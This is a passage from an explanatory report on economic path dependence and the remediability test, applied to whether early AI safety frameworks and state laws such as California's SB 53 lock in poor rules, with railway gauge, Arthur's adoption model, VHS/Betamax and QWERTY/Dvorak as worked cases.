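# Third-degree path dependence and the remediability test: when is a warning about locked-in AI safety rules justified?

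## How early choices become hard to leave, and why this is feared for AI safety rules

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on earlier choices as well as present circumstances. In the 1980s, economists began using the idea to explain how a market can settle on one technical standard and keep it for a century. They soon disagreed, and still do, about whether a market's settling on a poor standard is a mistake or just bad luck.

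The dispute now bears on AI regulation. In 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models began publishing safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on these frameworks, and a European Union code of practice has similar provisions. If lawmakers copy the first frameworks into law and the result is bad, will that be an avoidable error or bad luck?

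Locking in a poor AI safety rule may be an avoidable error or bad luck, and the sensible response depends on which. If it is an avoidable error, lawmakers are passing over a better rule that is available today, and they should stop and choose differently. If it is bad luck, they are doing as well as anyone could with what they know, and a critic can ask only that they leave themselves room to change course. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1995) proposed separating the two cases by asking whether a better alternative was knowable and feasible. Their test assumes that early choices can bind later ones, so this section first explains how that happens.

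### The width of a railway track

Most of the world's railways have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. Puffert, an economic historian who surveyed path dependence for the Economic History Association, traces this standard gauge to the British engineer George Stephenson. Stephenson had worked with it on the coal tramways of a few mines near Newcastle, where it dated from horse-drawn carts. When he built the first modern railways, he kept the gauge he knew and did not work out which width was best. Engineers since then have mostly favoured a broader gauge, but passenger trains that run at 300 kilometres an hour still use Stephenson's.

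The standard railway gauge is an example of path dependence. Someone who knew everything about locomotives, freight and the price of steel could not deduce the gauge, because it came from George Stephenson's earlier job.

The gauge spread because of increasing returns, which means that a choice becomes more attractive as more others make it. Trains can run straight through between connecting railways that share a gauge, which saves money and improves service. So a new line nearly always adopted the gauge of the line it joined, even when its own engineers preferred another, and this gave the next line one more reason to do the same.

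The railway gauge stays because of lock-in, a state that is hard to leave, whether or not it is worse than the alternatives. A railway that wanted a broader gauge would have to pay for new track and wheels and persuade its neighbours to convert too.

This section uses "lock-in" as a neutral term. In an example from the economist W. Brian Arthur, cars arrive all at once on an island where drivers have no habit of keeping left or right. Once one side of the road gets far enough ahead, everyone uses it, and after that no single driver can sensibly change. The drivers are locked in, but if the two sides are equally good, nobody has lost anything.

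### Arthur's two technologies

Arthur turned this kind of story into a small mathematical model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and again in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the article that made the idea famous. In the model, people arrive one after another, each with a machine that has just worn out. Each must replace it at once with technology A or technology B, and then keeps that choice. Arthur thought a technology's payoff rises with the number of earlier adopters because people learn from using it, and the lessons go into better versions.

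In the version that matters most here, everybody faces the same payoffs. They go up by one step for every ten people who have already chosen the technology:

| Previous adopters of that technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

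With *n* previous adopters, the payoff is 10 + *n*/10 from A and 4 + 3*n*/10 from B. Both are 13 at *n* = 30, and beyond that B's payoff is higher by a growing margin.

Yet nobody ever chooses B. The first person compares 10 with 4 and takes A. For the second, A has one user and a payoff slightly above 10, while B has none and a payoff that is still 4. After ninety people have taken A, the next one compares 19 for A with 4 for B. No one in the model ever chooses between the table's 19 for A and 31 for B, because the two technologies are never equally popular. Each person chooses correctly given what is on offer at the time, but everybody after the first few dozen would have been better off if the whole line had chosen B.

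If each successive block of ten adopters receives the payoff in its column, a hundred adopters of A collect 1,450 in total, 300 less than the 1,750 they would have collected from B.

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish two readings of the table, and the number of adopters needed before B is the better choice for the group depends on which is used. In the first, everyone's payoff keeps rising as others join, as it does for users of a common standard, and B is better if more than thirty people will adopt in total. In the second, which is the one Arthur meant, each person permanently keeps the payoff they got on adopting. B then needs more adopters to make up for the low payoffs of its early ones. Liebowitz and Margolis put this crossover at fifty adopters, though adding up the table in blocks of ten gives a tie at seventy. The exact figure does not affect Arthur's result that A takes the whole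 market however many people are still to come.

In this example, intervening early costs much less than intervening late. Suppose a government pays newcomers to take B. If it starts at the very beginning, it must cover a gap of 6 for each of the first ten people and 3 for each of the next ten, a total of 90. After that, B's payoff matches A's and B needs no more help. If the government waits until ninety people have A, the gap starts at 15 and closes only after fifty people have taken the subsidy, at a total cost of 450. Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies stop working once lock-in has set in. But intervention is cheapest when people know least about which technology deserves the help. Puffert recounts that Paul David, the other founder of this literature, had made a similar point in 1987, when he argued that lock-in may come before anyone knows the payoffs of the different paths.

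This version of the model leaves out history, since everyone has the same payoffs and A is certain to win. Arthur's second version adds chance. Half the people prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. In Puffert's figures, a newcomer gets 10 from the favourite and 8 from the other technology when neither has any users, and each technology's payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who have adopted it. While the technologies are about equally popular, each person takes the favourite. But once A leads by more than twenty users, even people who prefer B do better with A, and from then on everyone takes it. Arthur proved that one of the two technologies will end up with the entire market, but that even an observer who knows every payoff cannot predict which, because it depends on who happened to arrive early.

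Both versions make the strong assumptions that nobody can wait to see how things turn out, nobody gains or loses from what later arrivals do, and nobody owns B. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that an owner could sell B below cost to the first users and recover the money from later ones. They also noticed that Arthur never says what the people in the line know. A's victory looks like a mistake if someone could have known the whole table at the start, and like bad luck if no one could.

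Arthur thought that the most common case in real life fitted neither version. People adopt a technology because it suits current conditions. The conditions then change, but users and related equipment have already adapted to the technology, so better alternatives cannot get started. His examples were the programming language FORTRAN, the narrow gauge of British railways and the American system of colour television, all of which engineers had chosen for good reasons. People who worry about early AI rules fear a very similar process. A rule may be sensible for the models that exist when a legislature passes it, but models change faster than the legislature revises its rules.

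### What holds a choice in place

Arthur assumes that payoffs rise. The economic historian David asked what makes them rise and what then keeps people from switching, and he gave three conditions in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He drew them from the history of the typewriter keyboard. Other economists dispute the facts of that case, but the conditions apply equally well to the railways.

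Technical interrelatedness means that the parts of a system have to fit one another. Railway track and wheels wear out at different times, and whoever replaces one must match it to the other, so the gauge stays the same even after all the original equipment has been replaced. Similarly, the reporting forms, audit checklists and company tests in a regulatory regime may all refer to the same definitions, so no one can change one without changing the others.

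The second condition is economies of scale, meaning that a system costs each user less as more people adopt it. In regulation, for example, a company with customers in twenty states would much rather run one compliance system than twenty, so it will lobby the twenty-first legislature to copy the others.

David's third condition is the quasi-irreversibility of investment, which means that people have put money or effort into something they can't easily turn to another use. On his account, by the 1890s manufacturers could change a typewriter's layout cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn how to type, so manufacturers fitted the machines to the typists. Trained staff play the same role in regulation. A legislature can rewrite a definition in a single bill, but the inspectors, lawyers and compliance officers who have spent years learning the old one have to learn their work again.

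Puffert explains that interrelated parts and economies of scale make gradual change impractical, because a lone mover gains little, and rapid change expensive, because many people have to move together. Irreversible investments add switching costs. Expectations can contribute to lock-in even before these conditions are in place. David noted that a system may win merely because buyers expect it to, and Arthur found that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. A developer that expects California's rules to become the national pattern has reason to build its compliance department around them now.

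*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists two California laws on auditing that will sit alongside the state's main statute on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of auditors with government credentials, with selection criteria due in May 2027. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. The profession that might one day lose the most from a change in the rules therefore hardly exists yet, so on David's account the rules are comparatively easy to change now.

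### How company policies became templates for law

Most safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model that trigger stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's, for instance, is the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical education who want to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer tests its models for such abilities. If a model comes close to a threshold, the developer promises tighter security to prevent theft of the trained model and tighter limits on what users can do with it. Under most frameworks, the company also promises to hold a model back if the safeguards are not ready.

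METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve published policies as of December 2025, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page listed Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among the signatories without one at about that time.

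Nine of the twelve documents contain capability thresholds, and eight specify when the company would stop developing a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers, found that a company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54 per cent, three times the median company's score. The percentages depend on the assessors' criteria, but the gap between the median and the best existing practice is useful for judging whether something better was available. By the summer of 2026, five of the largest developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in America and Europe approached. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear lines of authority.

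The deadlines came from laws that had adopted the idea. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company defines and assesses its capability thresholds. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) credits the bill's disclosure rules to a group of experts that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to sort risks into tiers by model capability, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. METR prints passages from both texts beside passages from the companies' own policies, and they are clearly similar.

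New York and Illinois have since followed California in enacting laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, that the Californian law inspired the other two. We would expect this copying under increasing returns, but we would also expect it if California had found the best available design and the other states could see that. The copying alone therefore doesn't show whether anyone is stuck with a bad rule.

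Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma for policymakers, in which a law passed too early may entrench policies that do not work and a law passed too late may leave the public exposed to serious harm. They expect California's first decisions to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. These include which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. They propose treating SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws later. Newsom has already directed state agencies, in an executive order of September 2026, to draw up recommendations on compulsory independent verification, auditors who work inside the companies, and kill switches.

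The wording of companies' safety frameworks is unlikely to freeze. All twelve in METR's count provide for their own revision, and METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's versions from 1.0 to 3.4, released in under three years, with version 3.0 in February 2026. SB 53 leaves companies free to make such revisions because it prescribes the kind of document but leaves most of the contents to the developer. The requirement to publish this kind of document is harder to change. A developer that came to think capability thresholds were the wrong tool could say so in its next framework, but it would still have to publish one and explain its approach to thresholds in it. Removing that duty would require the legislature to amend the statute, and in California an ordinary bill takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of the members vote to treat it as urgent.

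## The test: was a better alternative knowable and feasible?

A rule can be hard to amend and still be the best rule available, so the difficulty of amending SB 53 doesn't show that California chose badly. Liebowitz and Margolis thought economists had muddled this point. They complained that readers who agree that early choices have lasting effects, as nearly everyone does, tend to also accept the much stronger claim that markets get stuck with products they could have avoided. So they sorted path dependence into three degrees, depending on whether an early choice did any harm and whether anyone could have prevented it.

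### Three degrees of path dependence

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists but does no harm and gives no cause for regret. Someone parts their hair on the left one morning for no particular reason and keeps doing it for life. A factory owner installs a power system for the machinery, knowing it will stay in place for decades and allowing for that from the start.

In second-degree path dependence, the choice proves worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that or feasibly done better at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that people will regret such a choice and find it costly to undo. They deny that it is inefficient "in any meaningful sense", because nobody had reason to choose differently given what was known at the time. Ignorance is the usual cause, but the cost of changing an institution can have the same effect, since people may discover a better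 arrangement that would cost more to introduce than it is worth.

Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error. People knew, or could have known, of a better alternative that they could feasibly have reached, yet they ended up with a worse one. The error can also be a present one, if people could move to something better now and do not. Liebowitz and Margolis call such errors "remediable". The abstract of the online copy has "irremediable" instead, but that must be a slip, because their whole argument depends on the error having a remedy.

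Their formal version starts with a choice at time t₀ of an action a₀ from the set A₀ of actions then open. The choice affects which actions are available later, and that is all path dependence means. Let V(a) stand for the discounted net benefit of an action: everything people gain from it less everything it costs them, with distant gains and costs counting for less than near ones. Then:

- a₀ is *path efficient* if A₀ contains no other action a₁ with V(a₁) greater than V(a₀).
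- a₀ is *ex ante path efficient* if, at t₀, nobody knows of an a₁ in A₀ with V(a₁) greater than V(a₀).

An "ex ante" judgment uses only what people knew when they chose, while an "ex post" judgment also uses what they learned afterwards. A second-degree error is ex ante path efficient but not path efficient, and a third-degree error is neither.

An ideal that nobody could have carried out does not count as an alternative, because a₁ has to come from A₀. V adds up gains and losses across everybody, so a change that makes some people poorer can still count as an improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis took this standard, which requires only that the winners gain more than the losers lose, from the economists John Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor.

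### One story about video recorders, told three ways

Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate the degrees of path dependence with home video recorders. Buyers had to choose between two incompatible formats, VHS and Betamax, and VHS won. People with the same format could swap tapes and rent the same films, so each buyer had a reason to choose the format others chose. Many people believed that Betamax was better. Liebowitz and Margolis did not, but they used that belief in their example to show how much must be added to the story to get from one degree to the next.

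Suppose the formats were equally good. One of them was going to win, but an economist who looked only at quality and cost could not have explained why it was VHS. This is first-degree path dependence, and it gives nobody grounds to complain about the outcome.

Now suppose that Betamax was better, with a finer picture and better special effects, but that its advantages emerged only over time. Early buyers did not realise, for instance, that Betamax would soon offer five-hour tapes. Choosing VHS was reasonable given what they knew and wrong only in hindsight, so the error is second-degree.

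Third-degree path dependence requires that people knew of a better alternative. For example, most buyers might have preferred Betamax from the start without any of them realising that the others did too, so a slim lead for VHS grew into dominance. Or everyone might understand today that switching to Betamax would be worth the cost, but still stay with VHS because everyone else has it.

Even then, Liebowitz and Margolis ask why nobody arranged the better outcome. Someone might have had to find out the plans of every possible buyer of a video recorder, at a cost greater than the better format was worth. In that case the better outcome was never feasible. The cost of organising a switch is as real as the cost of new machines, and including it makes this a case of second-degree path dependence, not third-degree. If a cheap survey of buyers would have been enough, the error was avoidable.

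### What the people in Arthur's line know

In Arthur's table, everybody takes technology A although a large group would do better with B. Whether this is a third-degree error depends, as Liebowitz and Margolis noticed, on how much of the table the people choosing can see.

Arthur had dealt with part of this question in 1983. His adopters know every version of both technologies available when they choose, and what each is worth to them, but that is only one column of the table. By his standard, an outcome was efficient if people had not passed over options worth more than the ones they took, whether or not anybody could have known it.

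With a technology like a common standard, everyone's payoff keeps rising as others join. If people know the whole payoff table and expect more than thirty adopters, they can all see that they will do best if everyone takes B, and that the others see this too. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that everyone taking B is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by switching alone. Everyone taking A is also an equilibrium if each person expects the rest to take it, so this alone doesn't show that people will choose B. But in Arthur's model people choose one at a time. The first can take B and count on the second to follow, because the second also does best when everyone takes B, so full knowledge prevents the lock-in.

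If nobody knows the payoffs in the table, everyone chooses A, and the error is second-degree at most. Liebowitz and Margolis add that if no one in the economy knows what a technology could return, it is hard to say that anyone has discovered that technology.

A third-degree error therefore requires that someone knows, or can find out, that B is better, while the adopters know little beyond the payoff on offer today. The person who knows must also fail to use that knowledge, even though they could buy B cheaply while people expect little of it and then make money by bringing adopters together. Liebowitz and Margolis call these conditions very restrictive.

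Knowing the payoffs in advance helps less if the table is read as Arthur intended, with each person permanently keeping the payoff they got on adopting. The first person in line may know that B will eventually yield 31, but choosing B still gives them 4 instead of 10, and the 31 goes to strangers further back. Liebowitz and Margolis observed that anyone who knew this table would rather wait than go first with either technology, but Arthur had ruled out waiting by assuming that everyone's old machine wears out. On this reading, B can win only if some of the later adopters' gains reach the early ones.

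Whether B is the better choice also depends on how much people mind waiting, because B's low payoffs come early and its high ones late. This is why the formal definition uses discounted benefits. If ten people adopt each year and each year's delay reduces a payoff's value by a fifth, a hundred successive adopters do slightly better with A, although B's undiscounted total is 300 higher. A critic who calls the choice of A a mistake is therefore assuming something about how much people mind waiting, even if the critic doesn't mention it.

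### How an owner could have rescued B

Liebowitz and Margolis compared the two technologies to two towns to show how an owner could use later gains to reward early adopters. Firms do better in a town where other firms have already settled, so none wants to arrive first. But a landowner who can charge high rents once the town fills up has reason to attract the first firms with cheap long leases, free infrastructure or cash. Likewise, the owner of a patent or copyright can subsidize a technology's first users and profit once others adopt it.

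In the table, suppose that B has an owner, A is free to use, and a hundred people will each adopt one or the other. A newcomer who takes A before it has any users gets 10, so the owner of B has to leave every adopter with at least 10. For the first twenty people, this takes 90 in subsidies, the same amount a government would have paid at the start. The third group of ten get exactly 10 from B. After that, B is worth more than 10 and the owner can charge the difference: 3 each from the fourth group, 6 from the fifth, and so on up to 21 from the last. The owner recovers the 90 by the fiftieth adopter and is 750 ahead by the hundredth.

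If the adopters had all locked into A, they would have collected 1,450 between them. With B and a sole owner who charges as much as possible, they keep 1,000. The total is 300 higher, so the rescue is an improvement by the Hicks-Kaldor standard, but the owner takes the whole increase plus 450 that the adopters would have had under A.

A rival would limit that. If A also has an owner, the two owners can bid against each other for adopters. The owner of A can give away at most 1,450, which is everything A will yield, and the owner of B can go up to 1,750. B wins, and its owner keeps no more than about 300. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that some people will hold out for better terms and others will try to benefit without paying. They answer that the owner of the better site can lose some of the gains this way and still outbid the other.

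How much the owner can afford to lose depends on a figure that Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) appear to have got wrong. Their encyclopedia entry, *Path Dependence*, gives the limit as 1,450 for A and 2,090 for B. It reproduces Arthur's table with eleven columns, the last for a technology that already has a hundred adopters. Puffert's copy stops at ninety, and its ten columns give totals for a hundred people of 1,450 for A and 1,750 for B. Adding up all eleven columns, which means counting 110 people, gives 1,650 for A and 2,090 for B. The entry therefore compares B's total for 110 adopters with A's total for 100, which raises B's margin from 300 to 640.

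Liebowitz and Margolis do not explain why they put the crossover at fifty adopters rather than seventy, though the owner of B breaks even at fifty in the example above. With a hundred adopters, B is the better technology whether the crossover is fifty or seventy, so their argument about ownership stands, but with less room for error than they claimed.

Arthur would not have disputed the arithmetic. He assumed that nobody owns either technology, and noted in 1983 that patented techniques and trade secrets do not meet this assumption. The two sides disagree about how often a technology worth having lacks an owner, or anyone else with a reason to promote it.

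Liebowitz and Margolis thought third-degree path dependence would be rare. A firm that can't patent a technology may be able to patent a variant. A large buyer may gain from the better technology even if nobody else adopts it. Adopters may also agree among themselves to use it. They need only ordinary foresight, like that of newlyweds who buy a dinner service for eight before they know three other couples in town. Lock-in also requires the worse technology to be ahead when few people use it and behind when many do, so the two must improve with use at different rates. Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that rival standards usually differ in this way.

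### The remediability test and its sources

Williamson (2009) calls this way of judging an arrangement the remediableness criterion in *Transaction Cost Economics*, his Nobel lecture in economics. An existing arrangement counts as efficient under this criterion unless someone can describe a better, feasible one and put it in place with an expected net gain. Liebowitz and Margolis did not invent the criterion, which this report calls the remediability test.

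Williamson traces the reasoning to Ronald Coase, who asked in 1960 what would happen if bargaining cost nothing. People who harm one another, for instance with smoke or noise, would then always bargain their way to an efficient result, whoever held the legal rights at first. Since that doesn't happen, Coase wanted economists to study a world in which bargaining is costly. Williamson thought that policy analysts had applied this lesson only to markets. They had a concept of market failure, which arises because private dealings are costly, but no matching concept of public failure, so they compared real markets with governments that could carry out any policy at no cost. Coase had made the same criticism of economists' treatment of regulation in 1964.

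The criterion corrects this by applying the same two conditions to firms, markets and governments. The alternative must be feasible, which rules out comparison with a costless ideal. The calculation must also include the cost of putting the alternative in place, so an arrangement that would be clearly better if both could start afresh may still not be worth moving to.

The table can illustrate this too. Suppose that a hundred people use A as a common standard and get 20 each, and that all of them would get 34 from B. If new machines cost 9 a head, switching leaves everyone 5 better off, and staying with A is a remediable error. Now add 6 a head for the meetings, lawyers and persuasion needed to move everyone at the same time. Switching would then leave everyone 1 worse off, so the criterion presumes A to be efficient. The verdict changes because the calculation now includes the cost of coordinating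 the move, while B's payoff and what people know about it stay the same.

Williamson allows an exception that does not appear in the three degrees. A critic can rebut the presumption by showing that the obstacles to the better arrangement are unfair. Williamson would let some political obstacles stand, because he thinks politics properly overrides economics at times, but not those with unacceptable origins, such as unfair discrimination. Among economic obstacles, an incumbent's past investments may be a good reason to delay a change, but its predatory behaviour is not. So a company that keeps a bad rule alive by honest argument would be treated differently from one that does so by underhand means, even if the rule and the cost of replacing it were identical.

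*The Theory of the Firm and Its Critics* (Foss and Klein, 2005) describes how critics objected that Williamson's theory explained the shape of firms as a solution to present problems and ignored their history. The economist Sidney Winter, for example, attributed the size of General Motors to a long series of past events. Williamson replied that history matters, but that under the remediability criterion its result is suboptimal only if someone can implement a better one with net gains. Foss and Klein caution that most empirical work on firms assumes the arrangements it observes are efficient, and that hardly anyone had tested whether they are.

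Demsetz, Calabresi and Dahlman, whom Liebowitz and Margolis cite alongside Coase, made similar arguments. In their framework, a critic has not demonstrated a market failure until they can point to a specific policy whose benefits would exceed its costs in the case at hand, including the costs of administering it. This shifts the burden of proof to the critic, who can't meet it just by producing a model in which markets fail or describing a better world.

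Liebowitz and Margolis denied that this view was "Panglossian", after Voltaire's Pangloss, who believes that all is for the best. An arrangement that passes the test may still be poor, and someone may later find a better one. They had a separate reason for expecting few arrangements to fail the test. When people know of a feasible improvement, those who stand to gain will pay for it, so someone can usually make money by removing the error. Evidence could overturn this prediction about markets, but the rule about who has to prove what does not depend on it.

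### Four questions for any claim of lock-in

In practice the test comes down to four questions, which anyone can put to a keyboard, a railway gauge or a statute:

1. What is the alternative?
2. Who knew, or could have known, that it was better?
3. Was it feasible at a cost below the gain, including the cost of getting people to adopt it?
4. Can people still switch at a net gain?

The test requires critics to identify a better alternative. Showing that a standard is old, accidental or clumsy is not enough, and neither is asking for "something more flexible" without saying what that would be.

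The question about knowledge is the hardest to apply, because "could have known" can be read very broadly. The formal definition of a third-degree error mentions only what people know, but in discussing the table, Liebowitz and Margolis also count what someone "could obtain". They classified two cases differently, although in both people could have learned more by spending more. The economist Robin Cowan had modelled a choice between technologies of unknown merit, in which every trial improves the technology and reveals more about it. Liebowitz and Margolis classed locking in the worse technology as a third-degree error, because a central planner who took into account what each trial would teach might avoid it. Arthur had suggested that motorists might have been wiser to adopt electric cars around 1900, since batteries would by now have had a century of improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis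 classed this case as second-degree path dependence and remarked that nobody could ever refute Arthur's suggestion.

The two verdicts are consistent if the test is whether people could have known that finding out was worth the expense. Cowan's planner can weigh the value of another trial before running it, whereas the case for electric cars depends on what a hundred years of research would have found, which no one can know. On this reading, ignorance is an excuse only when a reasonable amount of study would not have removed it. A legislature that skips an inexpensive pilot scheme and then writes a bad rule has made an avoidable error, even if nobody knew at the time that the rule was bad.

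Feasibility is political as well as financial. Liebowitz and Margolis cite Williamson's observation that politicians sometimes deliberately make a redistributive scheme hard to change, to bind the parties to a bargain. Once politicians have decided to redistribute, that rigidity may be unavoidable. Someone who proposes a more flexible scheme has to show that the parties would have agreed to it.

The last question separates errors that people could have avoided at the start from errors that they can put right today. Williamson's criterion looks at an existing arrangement and asks about today. Liebowitz and Margolis count a case as third-degree if a feasible improvement was available at either time, though they note that an opportunity that has gone for good is of no interest to policy. The answers can combine in four ways:

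| | People can still switch at a net gain | A switch would now cost more than it gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone could have done better at the start** | Avoidable then and fixable now. Change it. | Avoidable then, but not fixable now. Keep it, and learn from it. |
| **Nobody could have done better at the start** | Blameless then, but fixable now. Change it. | Second-degree. Keep it, with regret. |

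An arrangement can move between these boxes without itself changing, because knowledge and costs change around it. Suppose a legislature requires developers to build their safety frameworks around capability thresholds when nobody knows of anything better. If this turns out badly, the error is second-degree. Five years later, researchers find a better method, and amending the statute and retraining everyone who works with it would cost less than the improvement is worth. Leaving the rule alone is then a third-degree error, although passing it was not. If the legislature waits until an industry of auditors and consultants has grown up around the old method, switching may cost more than it is worth, which would turn a fixable error into a missed opportunity.

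## What the keyboard and video-recorder disputes established

Economists have argued longest over these questions in the cases of the typewriter keyboard and the home video recorder. The keyboard came first, when David used it in 1985 to show how a market could settle on the wrong standard. Newspapers and popular economics books were still repeating the story in the mid-1990s, after Liebowitz and Margolis had disputed its facts in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990).

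### David's history of the typewriter

The standard English keyboard is called QWERTY after the first six letters of its top row. David traced it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. In Sholes's machine, metal arms called typebars swung up and struck the underside of the paper, where the typist could not see the print. If the typist pressed two keys in quick succession, the typebars could clash and stick. Every later keystroke then printed the same letter until the typist lifted the carriage and noticed. Sholes began with the keys in alphabetical order and spent about six years improving the machine, rearranging the keys by trial and error to reduce the clashes. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout.

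QWERTY had only a small lead at first. David estimated that the United States had at most about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Some rival makers avoided typebar clashes by putting the type on a revolving sleeve or wheel. Two successful rivals, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, used a layout called the Ideal, which had a row of ten letters that can spell more than 70 per cent of English words. By the mid-1890s engineers no longer needed QWERTY to prevent jams. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

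David attributed QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which means typing without looking at the keys. Touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, and from the beginning its teachers adapted it to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could hire typists who knew the layout, and people learned QWERTY because offices had the machines.

David also thought the mistake was still costing money. August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a different layout in the 1930s, and the US Navy tested it during the Second World War. David reported that the Navy's experiments had recovered the cost of retraining typists on Dvorak's layout within ten days of full-time work. If that was right, almost any employer could have corrected the error of QWERTY at a profit.

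### Who ran the Navy tests

In *Typing Errors* (1996), an article for the magazine Reason, Liebowitz and Margolis describe their search for the Navy's report. They could not get it from the Navy's library, the Library of Congress or the National Archives. They eventually found a copy with an organisation called Dvorak International, in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse.

The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines for two hours a day. After 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY and gained 28 per cent from a starting speed of 29 words a minute.

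But the report measures the two gains differently. For the Dvorak group, it compares the first test with the last. For the QWERTY group, three of whom scored zero at the start, it compares the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Since people improve from test to test, averaging raises the starting speed and lowers the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Without that change, the gain would be somewhere above 50 per cent, much closer to the Dvorak group's 75 per cent but still below it.

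The report omits how the Navy chose either group and whether the QWERTY typists also had newly overhauled machines. The Dvorak group scored well above average for dexterity but typed very slowly at first, so they would probably have improved a great deal on any keyboard. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the patent, ran the experiment. According to Galbraith and Kay's history of the keyboard's design, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), the Navy ordered several thousand Dvorak typewriters because of the report, but the Treasury blocked the order.

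In the mid-1950s the federal government considered switching from QWERTY to Dvorak's keyboard layout and commissioned a study from Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University. Strong retrained ten government typists on Dvorak's layout for four hours a day. They took more than 25 days to get back to their old speeds. Strong then gave them further training while ten typists of similar skill practised on QWERTY, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. Strong concluded in 1956 that retraining would never pay for itself, and the government dropped the idea.

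The study tested only twenty typists, all of whom already knew QWERTY. It is good evidence that an office with trained staff should not have switched, but it is little help in deciding which layout a beginner should learn. The evidence on beginners is poor. Time magazine reported that teachers at a University of Chicago school found that children learned twice as fast on Dvorak's keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis object that Dvorak and his colleagues compared pupils at that school with pupils at ordinary high schools, who differed in age and ability and took different tests. These differences make the comparison worthless, but they don't show that QWERTY is as easy to learn as Dvorak's layout.

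### Would it pay to switch now?

The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cited put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2 to 6 per cent, according to Puffert. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, gave Puffert an estimate of about 10 per cent. Several trials suggest that retraining takes about 100 hours. In 1973, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6 per cent faster than before after 104 hours on Dvorak. In a 1978 study at Oregon State University, typists had regained up to 97.6 per cent of their old speed after 100 hours.

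Suppose, then, that a typist loses 100 hours of work to retraining and has the full advantage from then on. With 250 working days in a year, the typist recovers the lost work after:

| Dvorak's advantage | Hours of typing | At six hours a day | At one hour a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 3 years 4 months | 20 years |
| 6% | 1,667 | 1 year 1 month | 6 years 8 months |
| 10% | 1,000 | 8 months | 4 years |

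These figures overstate Dvorak's advantage because they ignore Strong's finding that the same training on QWERTY also makes typists faster. Even so, if Norman's estimate is right, a full-time typist with a long career ahead might have gained by switching, but someone who types for an hour a day would hardly gain at all. The Navy's ten days is far below any of these figures. By the same calculation, even with the 75 per cent gain that the Navy reported, a typist would need about 111 hours of typing to make up for 83 hours of training, or about 18 working days at six hours a day.

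Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the Navy's figures implied a return of 2,200 per cent a year, and asked why employers with large typing pools would have turned that down. David had already given a partial answer. An employer who pays to retrain a typist may lose the typist to another firm, so few employers had a reason to pay, which is why the Navy ran the experiment instead. That doesn't explain why typists did not pay for the training themselves if it was so valuable.

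On the last of the four questions, it is therefore fairly clear that most people who already type can no longer switch at a net gain. Puffert accepts that Liebowitz and Margolis were right about this. Computer users can reassign their keys for free, but they still have to learn the new layout. Galbraith and Kay cite research on 136 million keystrokes by 168,000 volunteers, in which the largest group were slow, careful typists, who would gain little from a faster layout.

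The answer is less clear for children who have not yet learned to type. They have nothing to unlearn, so even a small advantage might be worth having, but they will have to use other people's keyboards.

### The typing schools

Liebowitz and Margolis only partly answered the separate question of whether anyone could have done better in the 1890s.

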